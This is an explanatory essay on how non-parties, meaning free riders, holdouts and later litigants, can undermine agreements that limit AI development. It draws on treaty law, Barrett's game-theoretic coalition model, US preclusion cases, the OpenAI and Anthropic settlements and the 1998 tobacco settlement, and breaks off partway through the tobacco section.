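# Holdouts and non-parties in agreements on AI development

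## How outsiders can undo an agreement

An agreement on AI development is a promise by companies or states to limit what they build or how fast they build it, or to carry out certain checks before release. It binds only those who join. Non-parties, which are people, companies or states that have not joined, can benefit from others' restraint without limiting themselves, refuse to join until they get better terms, or ask a court to reopen what the others settled.

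This has become a practical problem for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The heads of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026 and again on November 30. Yet eleven weeks after the first call there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The existing commitments are voluntary, and not everyone has joined them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 has no penalties or timeline, and the heads of Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, though they attended the lunch where the other chief executives agreed to it, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission put their names to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control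 of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks for mandatory testing and for work towards an international institution. Neither the United States nor China is on the list. No treaty in force limits frontier AI, though several drafts exist.

### Free riders, holdouts and relitigants

A free rider benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. If nine of the ten countries around a sea cut their fishing, the tenth can keep fishing and will find more fish.

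A holdout refuses to join an agreement, either to get better terms or to block it. A property developer who needs a whole street and has bought every house but one will pay far more for the last house than for the first.

A relitigant brings a matter back to court after a judgment or settlement that should have ended it. For example, a factory and a residents' association settle a lawsuit over noise by agreeing on working hours, and then a neighbor who took no part in the case sues for shorter hours.

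It matters which of these a non-party is, because a remedy for one can make another worse. If members pay free riders to join, everyone who has not yet joined has a reason to hold out for payment too. A rule against late lawsuits protects a settlement from relitigants, but it may also shut out someone with a real grievance who never had a hearing. Some outsiders think the terms are bad. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November "regulatory capture", with costs that large labs can absorb and small firms cannot. Microsoft did not sign the accord, but that alone doesn't show what kind of outsider it is, if any. Two months later its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said publicly that there is no way forward without regulation.

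### What the law allows

A contract binds the people who agreed to it, and courts do not normally enforce it against anyone else. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets out the same principle for states. Under Article 26 a treaty binds its parties, and under Article 34 it creates no duties or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent.

The next four articles add detail to this rule and treat duties and rights differently. A third state takes on a duty only if the parties intend it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing (Article 35). A third state is presumed to assent to a right unless it indicates otherwise, but if it uses the right it must keep to the attached conditions (Article 36). Once a third state has accepted a duty, the parties need its consent to change or revoke that duty, unless they had agreed otherwise, and they may not withdraw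 a right they meant to be irrevocable (Article 37). Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still bind outsiders without their consent if it becomes customary international law, which usually takes a long record of states following it.

Under Article 24 of the Convention, a treaty with no rule on when it takes effect enters into force only once all the negotiating states have consented, so any one of them can block it. Under Article 40, an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines it, so if an AI treaty is amended to tighten its limits as AI improves, some members can remain outside the new limits.

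Members of a treaty cannot order an outsider to stop training a model, but they can change how they deal with it, for instance by refusing to sell it chips. A company that stays out of an agreement is in a weaker position than a state, because its own government can bind it by statute without its consent. Amodei argues for legislation on the grounds that only a law can guarantee that every company complies.

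### Ten players and a coalition of five

No outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so the treaty has to give its members reason to stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett treated this lack of an enforcer as the essential feature of environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A later version of Barrett's model, in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), is simple enough to work through by hand.

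Each player either restrains itself or doesn't, and z is the number who do. A player who doesn't gets bz, and a player who does gets −c + dz, where c is the cost of restraint, and b and d are the benefits that each player's restraint gives to unrestrained and restrained players, respectively. Suppose there are ten players, with b = d = 1 and c = 4. Each player's restraint then costs that player 4 and gives every player, including itself, 1.

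A player who restrains gives up 4 and gets 1 back, a net loss of 3, however many others restrain. Without an agreement, nobody restrains and everyone gets 0. If all ten restrain, each gets 10 − 4 = 6. Every player therefore prefers the full agreement to none, but would do better still as the only one outside it.

In the game, players first choose whether to join, then the members decide together whether to restrain, and finally each outsider decides for itself. The game is easiest to solve backward. Outsiders never restrain, because restraint always lowers their payoff by 3. If there are k members, restraining gives each of them k − 4, while not restraining gives each 0. Members restrain only if doing so leaves them strictly better off, so restraint requires at least five members.

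| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 (no restraint) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 9 |

Five is the only size at which members restrain and nobody gains by joining or leaving. If a member left, the remaining four would stop restraining, and the leaver's payoff would drop from 1 to 0. If an outsider joined, its payoff would drop from 5 to 2. At six or more, the other members continue to restrain after one leaves, so a member always gains 3 by leaving. The stable agreement produces a total of 30, compared with 60 for full membership. The five members get 1 each, together a sixth of the total, and the five outsiders get 5 each.

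Ten members can't hold the agreement together by threatening to abandon it if anyone leaves, because they wouldn't carry out the threat. The remaining nine would get 5 each by carrying on and 0 by stopping, and the player thinking of leaving can work that out too. Barrett requires that a threat be one the members would still want to carry out, as a group, when the time came. This requirement keeps the coalition small.

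In general, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number greater than c/d, up to the number of players. If the cost of restraint rises from 4 to 9, all ten players will join because the coalition now needs every one of them, but each gains only 1. If the cost falls to 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 8.5 to each player, but the stable coalition shrinks to two. Barrett concludes that treaties can sustain full cooperation among many countries only when the total gain from it is small.

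The model also assumes that members always keep their promises. Perfect inspection would not change the result, because the loss comes from players who never promised anything. This suggests that verification is only part of the problem for AI agreements.

The model can also include a penalty for anyone who stays out. With ten members, a player who leaves gets 9 minus the penalty, against 6 for staying, so any penalty above 3 keeps it in. The same threshold applies at every size from six up. A penalty above 3 also draws in outsiders once five players have joined, so membership grows to ten and stays there. Barrett credits the trade sanctions in the ozone treaty with deterring free riders in this way. But the threat may again not be believable. The nine remaining members gain only 1 each when the tenth returns, so if imposing the penalty would set each of them back by more than that, the tenth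 has reason to doubt that they will do it.

Among identical players, side payments to recruit a new member need some other commitment to keep the payers in the agreement. A sixth member would lose 3 by joining but bring the original five 1 each, or 5 in all, so they could cover its loss and still gain. But once it joins, the group no longer depends on any one of them. An original member who then leaves gets 5, compared with the 1.4 it keeps if it stays and pays its share.

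A minimum participation clause, under which the agreement takes effect only once enough players have joined, has a related problem. If the minimum is ten, a player who stays out gets 0 instead of 9, so in theory every player has a reason to join. But nine willing players could sign a new agreement without the tenth and get 5 each. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clause requires, and suggests that the clauses mostly help states coordinate and do little to deter free riding.

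A model like this predicts small coalitions, but real environmental treaties are often large. In *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, the economist Bård Harstad gives their average membership as 25 countries and offers an explanation based on what treaties leave out. Suppose a climate treaty limits emissions but not investment in green technology. If an expected member stays away, the others sign only a short-term agreement and wait for it to return. Countries invest less under a short-term agreement because whoever has the most green technology will face demands for the deepest cuts in the next round. The lower investment hurts every country, including the one that stayed away. The threat is believable because the others have their own reasons for signing a short-term agreement. Under some conditions, this can sustain a much larger coalition, even one that includes every country.

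I would not read the size of real treaties as a refutation of Barrett, though.

A treaty can attract many members by requiring little of them, and the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, whom Barrett cites, argue that states usually avoid deep cooperation. The bigger limitation of Barrett's model for AI is that its players are identical, while a handful of companies and two countries dominate the frontier. The model is also about states. Where the law lets companies cooperate, they can write a contract that a court can enforce.

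### When one outsider is enough

In the example, every act of restraint helps a little, regardless of who else joins. Greenhouse gas emissions work roughly this way, because each ton a country avoids emitting means one ton less in the air. The benefits add up, so an agreement with only five of ten possible members is still worth having.

Some people think a single uncontrolled superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, could be catastrophic for everyone. If they are right, one developer outside an agreement could undo all of its benefit. Economists call this kind of benefit "weakest-link" because the least careful player determines the result for everyone.

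If each player still gives up 4 by restraining, but gets 10 only when all ten restrain, full membership still gives each player 6. A player who leaves now gets 0, so nobody gains by free riding and no penalty is needed to keep members in. But if nine members restrain without the tenth, they lose 4 each. The tenth player also gains leverage as a holdout because its signature is worth 6 to each of the other nine, so it could in principle demand up to 54.

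*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument about states. It grants, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Rivals would then have reason to attack the project before it finished, rushing would make loss of control more likely, and even a controlled system would concentrate power dangerously at home. On this view, a state that understands these risks prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects others to. The paper calls this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. States would then most need a way to verify that nobody else is racing.

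The argument depends on every capable state seeing the danger the same way. A government that expects to win the race safely values leaving at well above 0, and if that value is above 6, it is again tempted to defect. The argument also depends on a sudden jump in capability. Katzke and Futerman accept that if progress were gradual, other states could keep up and no decisive advantage would follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely.

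Whether a partial agreement is worth signing depends on the kind of benefit it offers. If each member's participation adds to the benefit, members can start with whoever is willing and add others later. If the benefit depends strictly on the weakest link, they should refuse the burden until every capable developer has joined or lost the means to compete. AI probably involves both kinds of benefit. Fewer careless releases mean fewer accidents and less misuse even if some companies stay out, but protection against a single uncontrollable system may require everyone to join.

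One reply to the weakest-link view accepts the danger but holds that a partial slowdown still gains time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, argues that society may need the option to gain time to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. How long a partial agreement can delay the first dangerous system depends on its members' lead. Suppose they are nine months ahead of the nearest outsider. If they slow down by six months, the system arrives six months later. If they slow down by two years, the outsider builds it first, so the delay is only nine months and the members lose their lead. The delay is useful only if people use it to make the eventual system safer or to bring the outsider into the agreement.

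This is one reason Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls, which help preserve that lead. He has also argued for a partial limit that would slow AI's improvement of itself without stopping it. In a September passage quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety. A mild limit leaves members less exposed if somebody stays out. The employees' statement gives less reason to expect anyone to go first, since it describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

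### Devices against outsiders

Drafters and courts have six main devices for dealing with non-parties:

- An outsider penalty, such as a trade ban or a compulsory deposit, makes staying out cost more than it saves.
- Side payments compensate reluctant players for joining, in money, technology or easier terms.
- A minimum participation clause keeps an agreement from taking effect until enough parties, or particular ones, have joined.
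- A competitor clause lets a party relax its own limits if an outsider exceeds them.
- A most-favored-nation clause promises earlier parties any better terms that a later party gets, which makes it expensive to reward a holdout.
- Preclusion, the rules by which an earlier judgment bars a later claim or the reopening of a decided issue, limits relitigation.

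## Court settlements and the people outside them: Birmingham, OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In October OpenAI accepted terms from two state attorneys general so it could restructure its business. People outside both deals still had lawsuits to pursue. Whether a deal can stop those lawsuits depends largely on the law of preclusion, which US courts developed in disputes over railroads, fire departments and old airplanes.

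### What a settlement ends

Claim preclusion stops someone from suing the same opponent twice over the same events. After a final judgment, it bars the arguments a person could have made as well as those they did make. A patient who sues a surgeon over an operation and loses cannot sue again with a better legal theory.

Issue preclusion stops someone from contesting a particular question again, even in a lawsuit about something else. It applies only if the parties actually fought over the question, the court decided it, and the judgment depended on the answer. If a court finds after a trial that a factory's filter was defective, the owner may have to accept that finding in a later case about a different leak.

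A settlement normally prevents the plaintiff from bringing the same claim again (claim preclusion) but leaves the disputed issues open in later cases (no issue preclusion). The judge usually dismisses the case "with prejudice", so the plaintiff cannot refile it, but no court has decided who was right. The two sides often settle to avoid that decision. The US Supreme Court treated this as the ordinary rule in *Arizona v. California* (2000), a dispute over the Colorado River, though parties can agree otherwise. So if an AI company settles with a hospital over a harmful error by its model, that hospital cannot sue again over the error. Another hospital can still bring its own case, and neither side in that case can use the settlement as a finding that the model was or wasn't safe.

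Most settlements also contain a release, a promise to give up stated claims. It can be broader or narrower than the lawsuit, but as a contract it binds only the people who give it.

### The Birmingham firefighters

In 1974 a group of black people and a branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued the city of Birmingham, Alabama, and the county personnel board for discrimination in hiring and promotion. They settled in 1981 through consent decrees, settlements that a judge approves and can enforce as court orders. The decrees set goals for hiring and promoting black firefighters. Before approving them, the judge had notices published in local newspapers and held a hearing, where a firefighters' association objected. The association asked to join the case only after the hearing, and the judge refused because the request came too late.

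Another group of white firefighters then sued the city and the board, arguing that because of their race they were losing promotions to less qualified black colleagues. A trial judge barred the suit, ruling that they had passed up their chance to intervene in the original case, as Education Week (1989) reported. Most federal appeals courts at the time would have agreed with him. In *Martin v. Wilks* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the firefighters could sue.

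Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that two groups cannot settle the claims of a third group that has not agreed. Someone who hears about a lawsuit has no duty to intervene in it. If the parties want the result to bind an outsider, they must bring the outsider into the case, a step called joinder. Rehnquist thought this burden was fair because the parties know best what they are asking for and whom it might hurt. The city's side objected that the rule would discourage settlements, since an employer could rarely identify and join everyone affected. The US Supreme Court majority replied that requiring the parties to join outsiders would make it just as easy to settle with everyone at once as requiring outsiders to intervene.

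Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, distinguished between taking away an outsider's legal rights and affecting the outsider in practice. A decree that gives one employee a promotion inevitably affects whoever else wanted it. He thought people who stood by while the court considered the decree should not be able to attack it later unless they could show something like fraud or collusion.

After the ruling, white firefighters could sue Birmingham if it followed the decree, and the court could hold the city in contempt if it didn't. In 1994, thirteen years after the settlement, people who had never signed it helped undo part of it when a federal appeals court held the city's promotion goal for fire lieutenants unlawful.

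Congress responded sooner, in section 108 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991. When an employment practice carries out a court judgment or consent decree in a discrimination case, the section bars two groups of people from challenging it later. The first group had actual notice, before the judge entered the decree, that it might harm their interests and legal rights and that they could object by a stated date, and had a reasonable opportunity to do so. The second group had their interests adequately represented by an earlier challenger who raised the same legal grounds on similar facts, unless the law or the facts have changed since.

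Anyone can still attack a decree that the parties obtained by fraud or collusion, that is plainly invalid, or that the court had no jurisdiction to enter. The section also preserves the constitutional right to due process. It protects a decree best against challenges from people whom the parties can find and notify. Someone who applies to the fire department ten years after the decree could not have had notice in time, so a city would have to show that an earlier challenger represented that person.

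### Judgments that bind outsiders

Some courts tried to close the gap without Congress by treating an outsider as "virtually represented" if a party in the earlier case had similar interests. The Supreme Court considered this approach in a dispute over a vintage airplane. Greg Herrick asked the Federal Aviation Administration for technical documents about the plane, sued when the agency refused, and lost. His friend Brent Taylor then asked for the same documents and sued with the same lawyer. The lower courts held that Herrick's loss bound Taylor.

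All nine justices disagreed. The US Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008) kept the general rule that a judgment does not bind a non-party and grouped the established exceptions under six headings:

- The outsider agreed to accept the result. Companies with similar disputes sometimes do this with a test case, and bondholders do something similar when they buy bonds that let a majority change the terms.
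- The outsider has a particular legal relationship with a party. A ruling on a property line, for example, binds whoever buys the house next.
- A party with the same interests adequately represented the outsider, as in a properly run class action or a suit by a trustee.
- The outsider controlled the earlier lawsuit, for instance by directing a party's lawyers.
- The outsider is suing as a proxy for someone who already lost.
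- A statute cuts off later suits in a way that respects due process, as bankruptcy and probate law do.

Friendship and a shared lawyer did not fit any of these, so the justices sent the case back to the lower courts to check whether Taylor was acting as Herrick's agent.

Representation also requires more than a shared interest. Either the court in the earlier case must have taken care to protect outsiders, or the person suing must have understood that they were acting for others. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion Recap* describes a previous decision in which the Supreme Court let a group of Alabama taxpayers challenge a tax that other taxpayers had already challenged unsuccessfully. Both groups wanted the same thing, but nobody in the first suit had been protecting the second group's interests.

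Companies in the same corporate family do not automatically count as one party. In August 2026 a federal appeals court applied the *Taylor* exceptions to a produce company and its subsidiary and held that claim preclusion did not bar a suit against one of them, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Williams v. Mastronardi Produce-USA, Inc* (2026). The trial judge had dismissed the suit because of the companies' close relationship.

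Class actions are the main way to bind large numbers of people who never come to court. A few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the judge decides whether to certify the group as a class. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge must find that the named plaintiffs and their lawyers will represent the class adequately, and that any settlement is fair, reasonable and adequate. In a typical case about money, class members must also get the best notice practicable and a chance to opt out. Those who opt out give up the payment but keep the right to sue, while those who ignore the notice are bound by the settlement.

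People who have not been hurt yet are the hardest to represent adequately. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement over asbestos because it combined people who were already ill with people who might become ill decades later. Those already ill wanted large payments immediately, but the others needed the money to last, and no one had negotiated separately for them.

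A bankruptcy plan can also bind creditors who vote against it, but *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) limits whom the plan can protect. Purdue made the opioid painkiller OxyContin and went bankrupt because of lawsuits. Its owners, the Sackler family, did not file for bankruptcy themselves, but offered up to $6 billion towards the plan on condition that it end opioid claims against them, including claims by people who had not consented.

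The justices held, by five votes to four, that the bankruptcy code does not allow this. The majority objected that the Sacklers would get much the same protection as a bankrupt person without handing over their assets as a bankrupt person must. The dissenters answered that the releases had brought in the money, and that victims could end up with far less without them. The parties later negotiated a new plan in which the family pays more and only consenting creditors release it. A bankruptcy judge approved the plan in November 2025.

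Sometimes an outsider wants to use a judgment rather than escape one. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Securities and Exchange Commission had already proved at trial that Parklane misled its shareholders about a merger. The Supreme Court let shareholders rely on that finding in their own lawsuit. This is one-sided, because a win for Parklane would not have bound the shareholders.

The justices therefore gave trial judges discretion to refuse. In their example, 50 injured passengers sue a railroad one at a time, and it wins the first 25 cases and then loses one. It would be unfair if the remaining passengers won automatically. A judge may also refuse if the outsider could easily have joined the earlier case, or if the defendant had little reason to fight it hard. A company with a 90% chance of winning each of 20 independent trials would have an 88% chance of losing at least one.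 If it settles before trial, there is no finding for anyone else to use.

### OpenAI's terms and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to restructure so that the nonprofit would no longer oversee its business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so Delaware's attorney general reviewed the plan, as did California's, because OpenAI holds assets there. OpenAI then changed the plan so that the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

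The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), published the next day, set out largely matching terms. The nonprofit's board appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee stays within the nonprofit and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but cannot sit on that board. California also gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission.

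These terms settle who makes decisions but do not limit what OpenAI may train. The committee can halt a release but is not required to. The nonprofit also keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board can choose to give up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called that control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

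Elon Musk filed his federal case on August 5, 2024, according to the docket in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, more than a year before the attorneys general agreed to their terms. Musk co-founded OpenAI and put in $38 million in its early years. He accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman's top deputy of turning it towards profit behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

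Those terms could not end Musk's case. He had not signed them, and no court had entered a judgment on them, so claim preclusion could not apply. The California Attorney General had also agreed to a paragraph headed "No impact on any other case", under which the terms apply only to the parties and do not determine the parties' rights in other litigation. Even a court judgment might not have ended Musk's case, because an attorney general can represent the public's interest in a charity, but Musk claimed that OpenAI had wronged him as a donor, mostly through events years earlier.

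The limits on who may sue for a charity gave OpenAI better protection. Musk started with 26 claims, three of them on behalf of the nonprofit, and the court dismissed those three because he had no standing. Three weeks before trial, he asked for much broader remedies. According to OpenAI's response (2026), he wanted the court to unwind the October 2025 restructuring, remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and supervise future product releases. OpenAI objected that these requests came far too late and would displace the two attorneys general, who had spent over a year on their review. The filing is one side's account, but it shows how much an outsider might ask a court to reopen after regulators have approved a deal.

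On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Microsoft, which Musk had accused of aiding the breach with a $10 billion investment, won on the same grounds, the Daily Journal reported. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". According to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be hard to win because the timing was a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's finding.

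The jury answered only questions about the time limit, as the verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026) shows, so the case did not decide whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. California could also revisit the matter, since its promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given it accurate and complete information. The restructuring survived Musk's challenge because he sued too late. If he had sued in time, OpenAI would have had to defend itself on the merits, whatever it had promised the attorneys general.

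### Anthropic and the owners of 482,460 books

*Bartz v. Anthropic* was a class action, so its settlement could bind people who took no part in it. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), Judge William Alsup had ruled that AI companies may train models on books they bought legally, but that this did not excuse pirated copies. He then certified a class of copyright owners, and the two sides settled before trial. After Alsup retired, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

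The class covers a fixed list of 482,460 works. Each must have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and a copyright registration made by set deadlines. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential class members, and the notices that did not bounce covered 99.5% of the works. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of the list. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites estimates that participation in class settlements averages below 10%. The payment of about $3,000 per work, before costs and fees, presumably increased participation.

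What a copyright owner can still do depends on which of four groups the owner is in:

| Copyright owner | Payment | Can still sue over the past downloading? |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | About $3,000 per work, often shared with a publisher | No |
| On the list, did nothing | Only if a co-owner's claim names them | No |
| Opted out in time | None | Yes |
| Book not on the list | None | Yes |

The second row covers roughly 40,000 works. Their owners are in a very different position from Birmingham's white firefighters, who could ignore the newspaper notices without losing anything.

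The release is narrow. Class members give up claims over Anthropic's past copying of listed works, up to the point where a model produces output. They keep any claims about outputs and about Anthropic's conduct on or after August 25, 2025. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence, but the settlement does not restrict its future training. Some objectors asked for licensing schemes, the deletion of AI models or an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín overruled them because these requests went beyond the settlement. She struck objections from people outside the class because they had no standing to object and the settlement did not affect their claims.

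The 350 valid opt-outs that arrived on time covered 1,802 works, less than 0.4% of the list. The owners of those works together turned down about $5.4 million before costs. If they all won the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work for willful infringement, Anthropic would owe them about $270 million. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, it would owe less than $1.4 million. Opting out is therefore a gamble on a large award, though some people may also do it because they want a trial.

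By July 2026 about a third of these people had sued, according to Writer Beware. The journalist John Carreyrou and five other authors sued Anthropic and several other AI companies in December 2025. They kept their claims separate instead of forming a class, arguing that class settlements resolve valuable claims "for pennies on the dollar". The court has since split off most of the other companies from the case. Daniel Benjamin Gilbert sued in May 2026 and also wants a ruling that his publisher, Wiley, cannot share in anything he wins. Wiley had filed a claim under the settlement, but when one owner of a work opts out, the other owners are excluded too.

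In June a group of 100 authors, estates and publishers filed the largest of these suits, *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*. Some had opted out on time, and others were asking to opt out late. They also sued Anthropic co-founders Amodei and Benjamin Mann personally, and each plaintiff wants a separate jury trial. Besides damages, they want the court to order the destruction of infringing copies and forbid future infringement of their works.

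A law firm called ClaimsHero organized some of the holdouts, recruiting authors with the prospect of much larger awards. The court made the firm change its tactics because it had not made clear that signing up meant leaving the settlement. The opt-out deadline also limited such recruitment. Martínez-Olguín refused most late requests, partly because letting people leave months late would undermine the settlement's finality. She made exceptions for the novelist Laura Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke and could not understand the English notice, and for Esquivel's nephew and co-author, who missed the deadline by a week.

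People inside a settlement can also delay it, because payments cannot begin until any appeals against the approval are over. By September 2, 2026, Writer Beware had recorded three notices of appeal. Two came from law firms that wanted a share of the legal fees, and those appeals might not delay payments. The third came from a class member who objected to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. One member's appeal can therefore delay payments to the owners of 440,490 claimed works, even if it eventually fails.

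### A settlement that limits AI development

Suppose several states sue a leading AI company over dangerous training practices. The company settles and agrees not to train a model above a certain size for three years. A judge enters the deal as a consent decree.

The decree binds the company and the states that signed. It does not bind a rival company, which can keep training and may gain customers, like the free riders in Barrett's model. States that stayed out of the case, and people whom the company's models have already harmed, can still sue for damages or stricter limits. People who lose out because of the decree may sue too, including customers to whom the company had promised a larger model. If several AI companies settled together, a customer could argue that competitors had agreed to restrict output in breach of antitrust law. Like Birmingham, the companies could then be sued for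 obeying the decree and face contempt proceedings for ignoring it.

The parties could use joinder to bring in outsiders they can identify, such as the company's largest customers and neighboring states, so that the court hears the outsiders' objections before it rules. But joinder does not let a judge impose the settlement on a rival. In *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a consent decree cannot impose duties on a party that did not agree to it, or dispose of that party's claims. A rival that refuses to settle is entitled to have the court decide the case against it on the merits, and if the rival has broken no law, there may be no case.

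Public notice and a hearing would let the judge learn who objects and why. But under *Martin*, the Birmingham case, notice and a hearing do not by themselves bind people outside the settlement. Congress could change that for AI decrees by passing a version of section 108, which now covers only employment practices. The new version would bar challenges from people who knew of a proposed limit and had a fair chance to object.

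Certifying a class could bind many people with claims against the company. When a class seeks an order about the defendant's conduct rather than money, Rule 23 allows a class whose members cannot opt out, which suits a limit on training better than the *Bartz* model does. But the lawyers would first have to show that the class had suffered a real injury or faced an imminent one. A class of everyone a future AI system might harm would have the same problem that defeated the asbestos settlement, because its members' interests differ and most do not yet know they have a claim.

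The release needs the most care, because a company that accepts a limit on its future work will probably want protection from future lawsuits in return, and judges are wary of granting it. In 2011 a federal judge rejected a settlement between Google and authors over scanned books, in part because it would have released claims about future conduct. A safer release would cover stated past acts, name each subsidiary it protects and exclude later harms, as the *Bartz* release does. Many class settlements also let the defendant withdraw if too many people opt out, which works as a minimum participation clause.

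Binding rival companies still requires a statute, so the US states that settled with the largest cigarette makers in 1998 turned to their legislatures.

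## The 1998 tobacco settlement and the manufacturers that did not join

In the 1990s US states sued cigarette makers to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota each settled separately. In November 1998 the other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard.

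The companies promised to pay the states every year in perpetuity. The base amount rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2018 onward, before adjustments for inflation and the number of cigarettes sold. The companies also gave up cartoon characters such as Joe Camel, most outdoor advertising, branded merchandise and most brand sponsorships.

In return, the states dropped their lawsuits and released the companies from claims over past conduct and from future claims for money based on people's use of tobacco products or exposure to them. Judges have been wary of releasing future claims in class actions, but here the states were mostly giving up their own claims. Individual smokers can still sue over their own injuries.

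The companies passed the cost of the settlement on to smokers. *Upstart brands hurt Big Tobacco*, a news story from January 2004, reports that they more than doubled the wholesale price of cigarettes, which brought in far more than they needed for the settlement. A manufacturer outside the settlement owed the states nothing and could still rent billboards. It could also free-ride on the price increase, which the settlement had helped cause, by charging much less than the new price and still making a profit.

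### How the agreement dealt with outsiders

The negotiators expected this problem and built several defenses into the agreement, including a reward for joining early. A small manufacturer that signed within 60 days owed nothing unless its market share rose above its 1998 level or 125% of its 1997 level, whichever was higher. A company with 0.4% of the market in both years could grow to 0.5% without paying. One that signed later had to pay on every cigarette and make up the payments it had missed, with interest. Because waiting reduced the benefit, the offer gave manufacturers less reason to hold out for more, as side payments can tempt outsiders to do.

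Seventeen smaller manufacturers had signed the agreement by the end of March 1999, according to *The Non-Participating Manufacturers Adjustment And The Model Statute*, an October 1999 guide from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The guide suggests that they mainly wanted the release. By October 2018 the agreement had more than 50 participating manufacturers, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019).

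Another defense cuts the payments to the states if participating companies lose market share to outsiders. The agreement calls this the non-participating manufacturer adjustment. An auditor takes the share that the current participants held in 1997, subtracts two percentage points as an allowance, and then subtracts their share in the year in question. The result is the market share loss. For losses up to 16⅔ points, the formula is:

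potential cut (%) = 3 × market share loss (in percentage points)

Above 16⅔ points the cut grows more slowly, and it would reach 100% only if the participants had no sales left.

For example, the companies participating in 2003 had held 99.58% of the market in 1997, so their baseline was 97.58%. Their share in 2003 was 91.64%, which was 5.94 points below that baseline. Three times that loss is 17.83%, which came to $1.148 billion, according to *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (2023) from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), which helps the states run the settlement.

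The cut applies only if a firm of economists also finds that the settlement's disadvantages were a significant factor in the loss. It does not apply in a year when the earliest participants ship more cigarettes than they did in 1997.

The third defense is a penalty on outsiders. Only state legislatures could impose it, so the agreement includes a model law for them to pass. The law requires any manufacturer whose cigarettes reach consumers in the state to either join the settlement or put a fixed sum per cigarette into escrow, an account at an independent bank. The deposit began at about 19 cents for a pack of 20 in 1999 and rose to about 38 cents from 2007, before adjustment for inflation. A manufacturer that knowingly fails to make the deposit can owe a penalty of up to three times the missing amount. After a second knowing violation, it can lose the right to sell in the state for up to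 two years.

The manufacturer receives the interest on its deposit, and the state can use the principal only to collect on a judgment or settlement against that manufacturer. Whatever remains after 25 years goes back to the manufacturer, so the deposit is not a tax. Suppose a company earns 4% in escrow but could earn 8% by investing in its own business. In present value, each dollar it deposits costs it about 43 cents, so a 38-cent deposit costs about 16 cents. A participant never gets its payment back, but it receives a release that the outsider doesn't get.

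### How the states became enforcers

A state avoids the payment cut if it had such a law in force and "diligently enforced" it throughout the year. Its share of the cut then falls on the states that did not.

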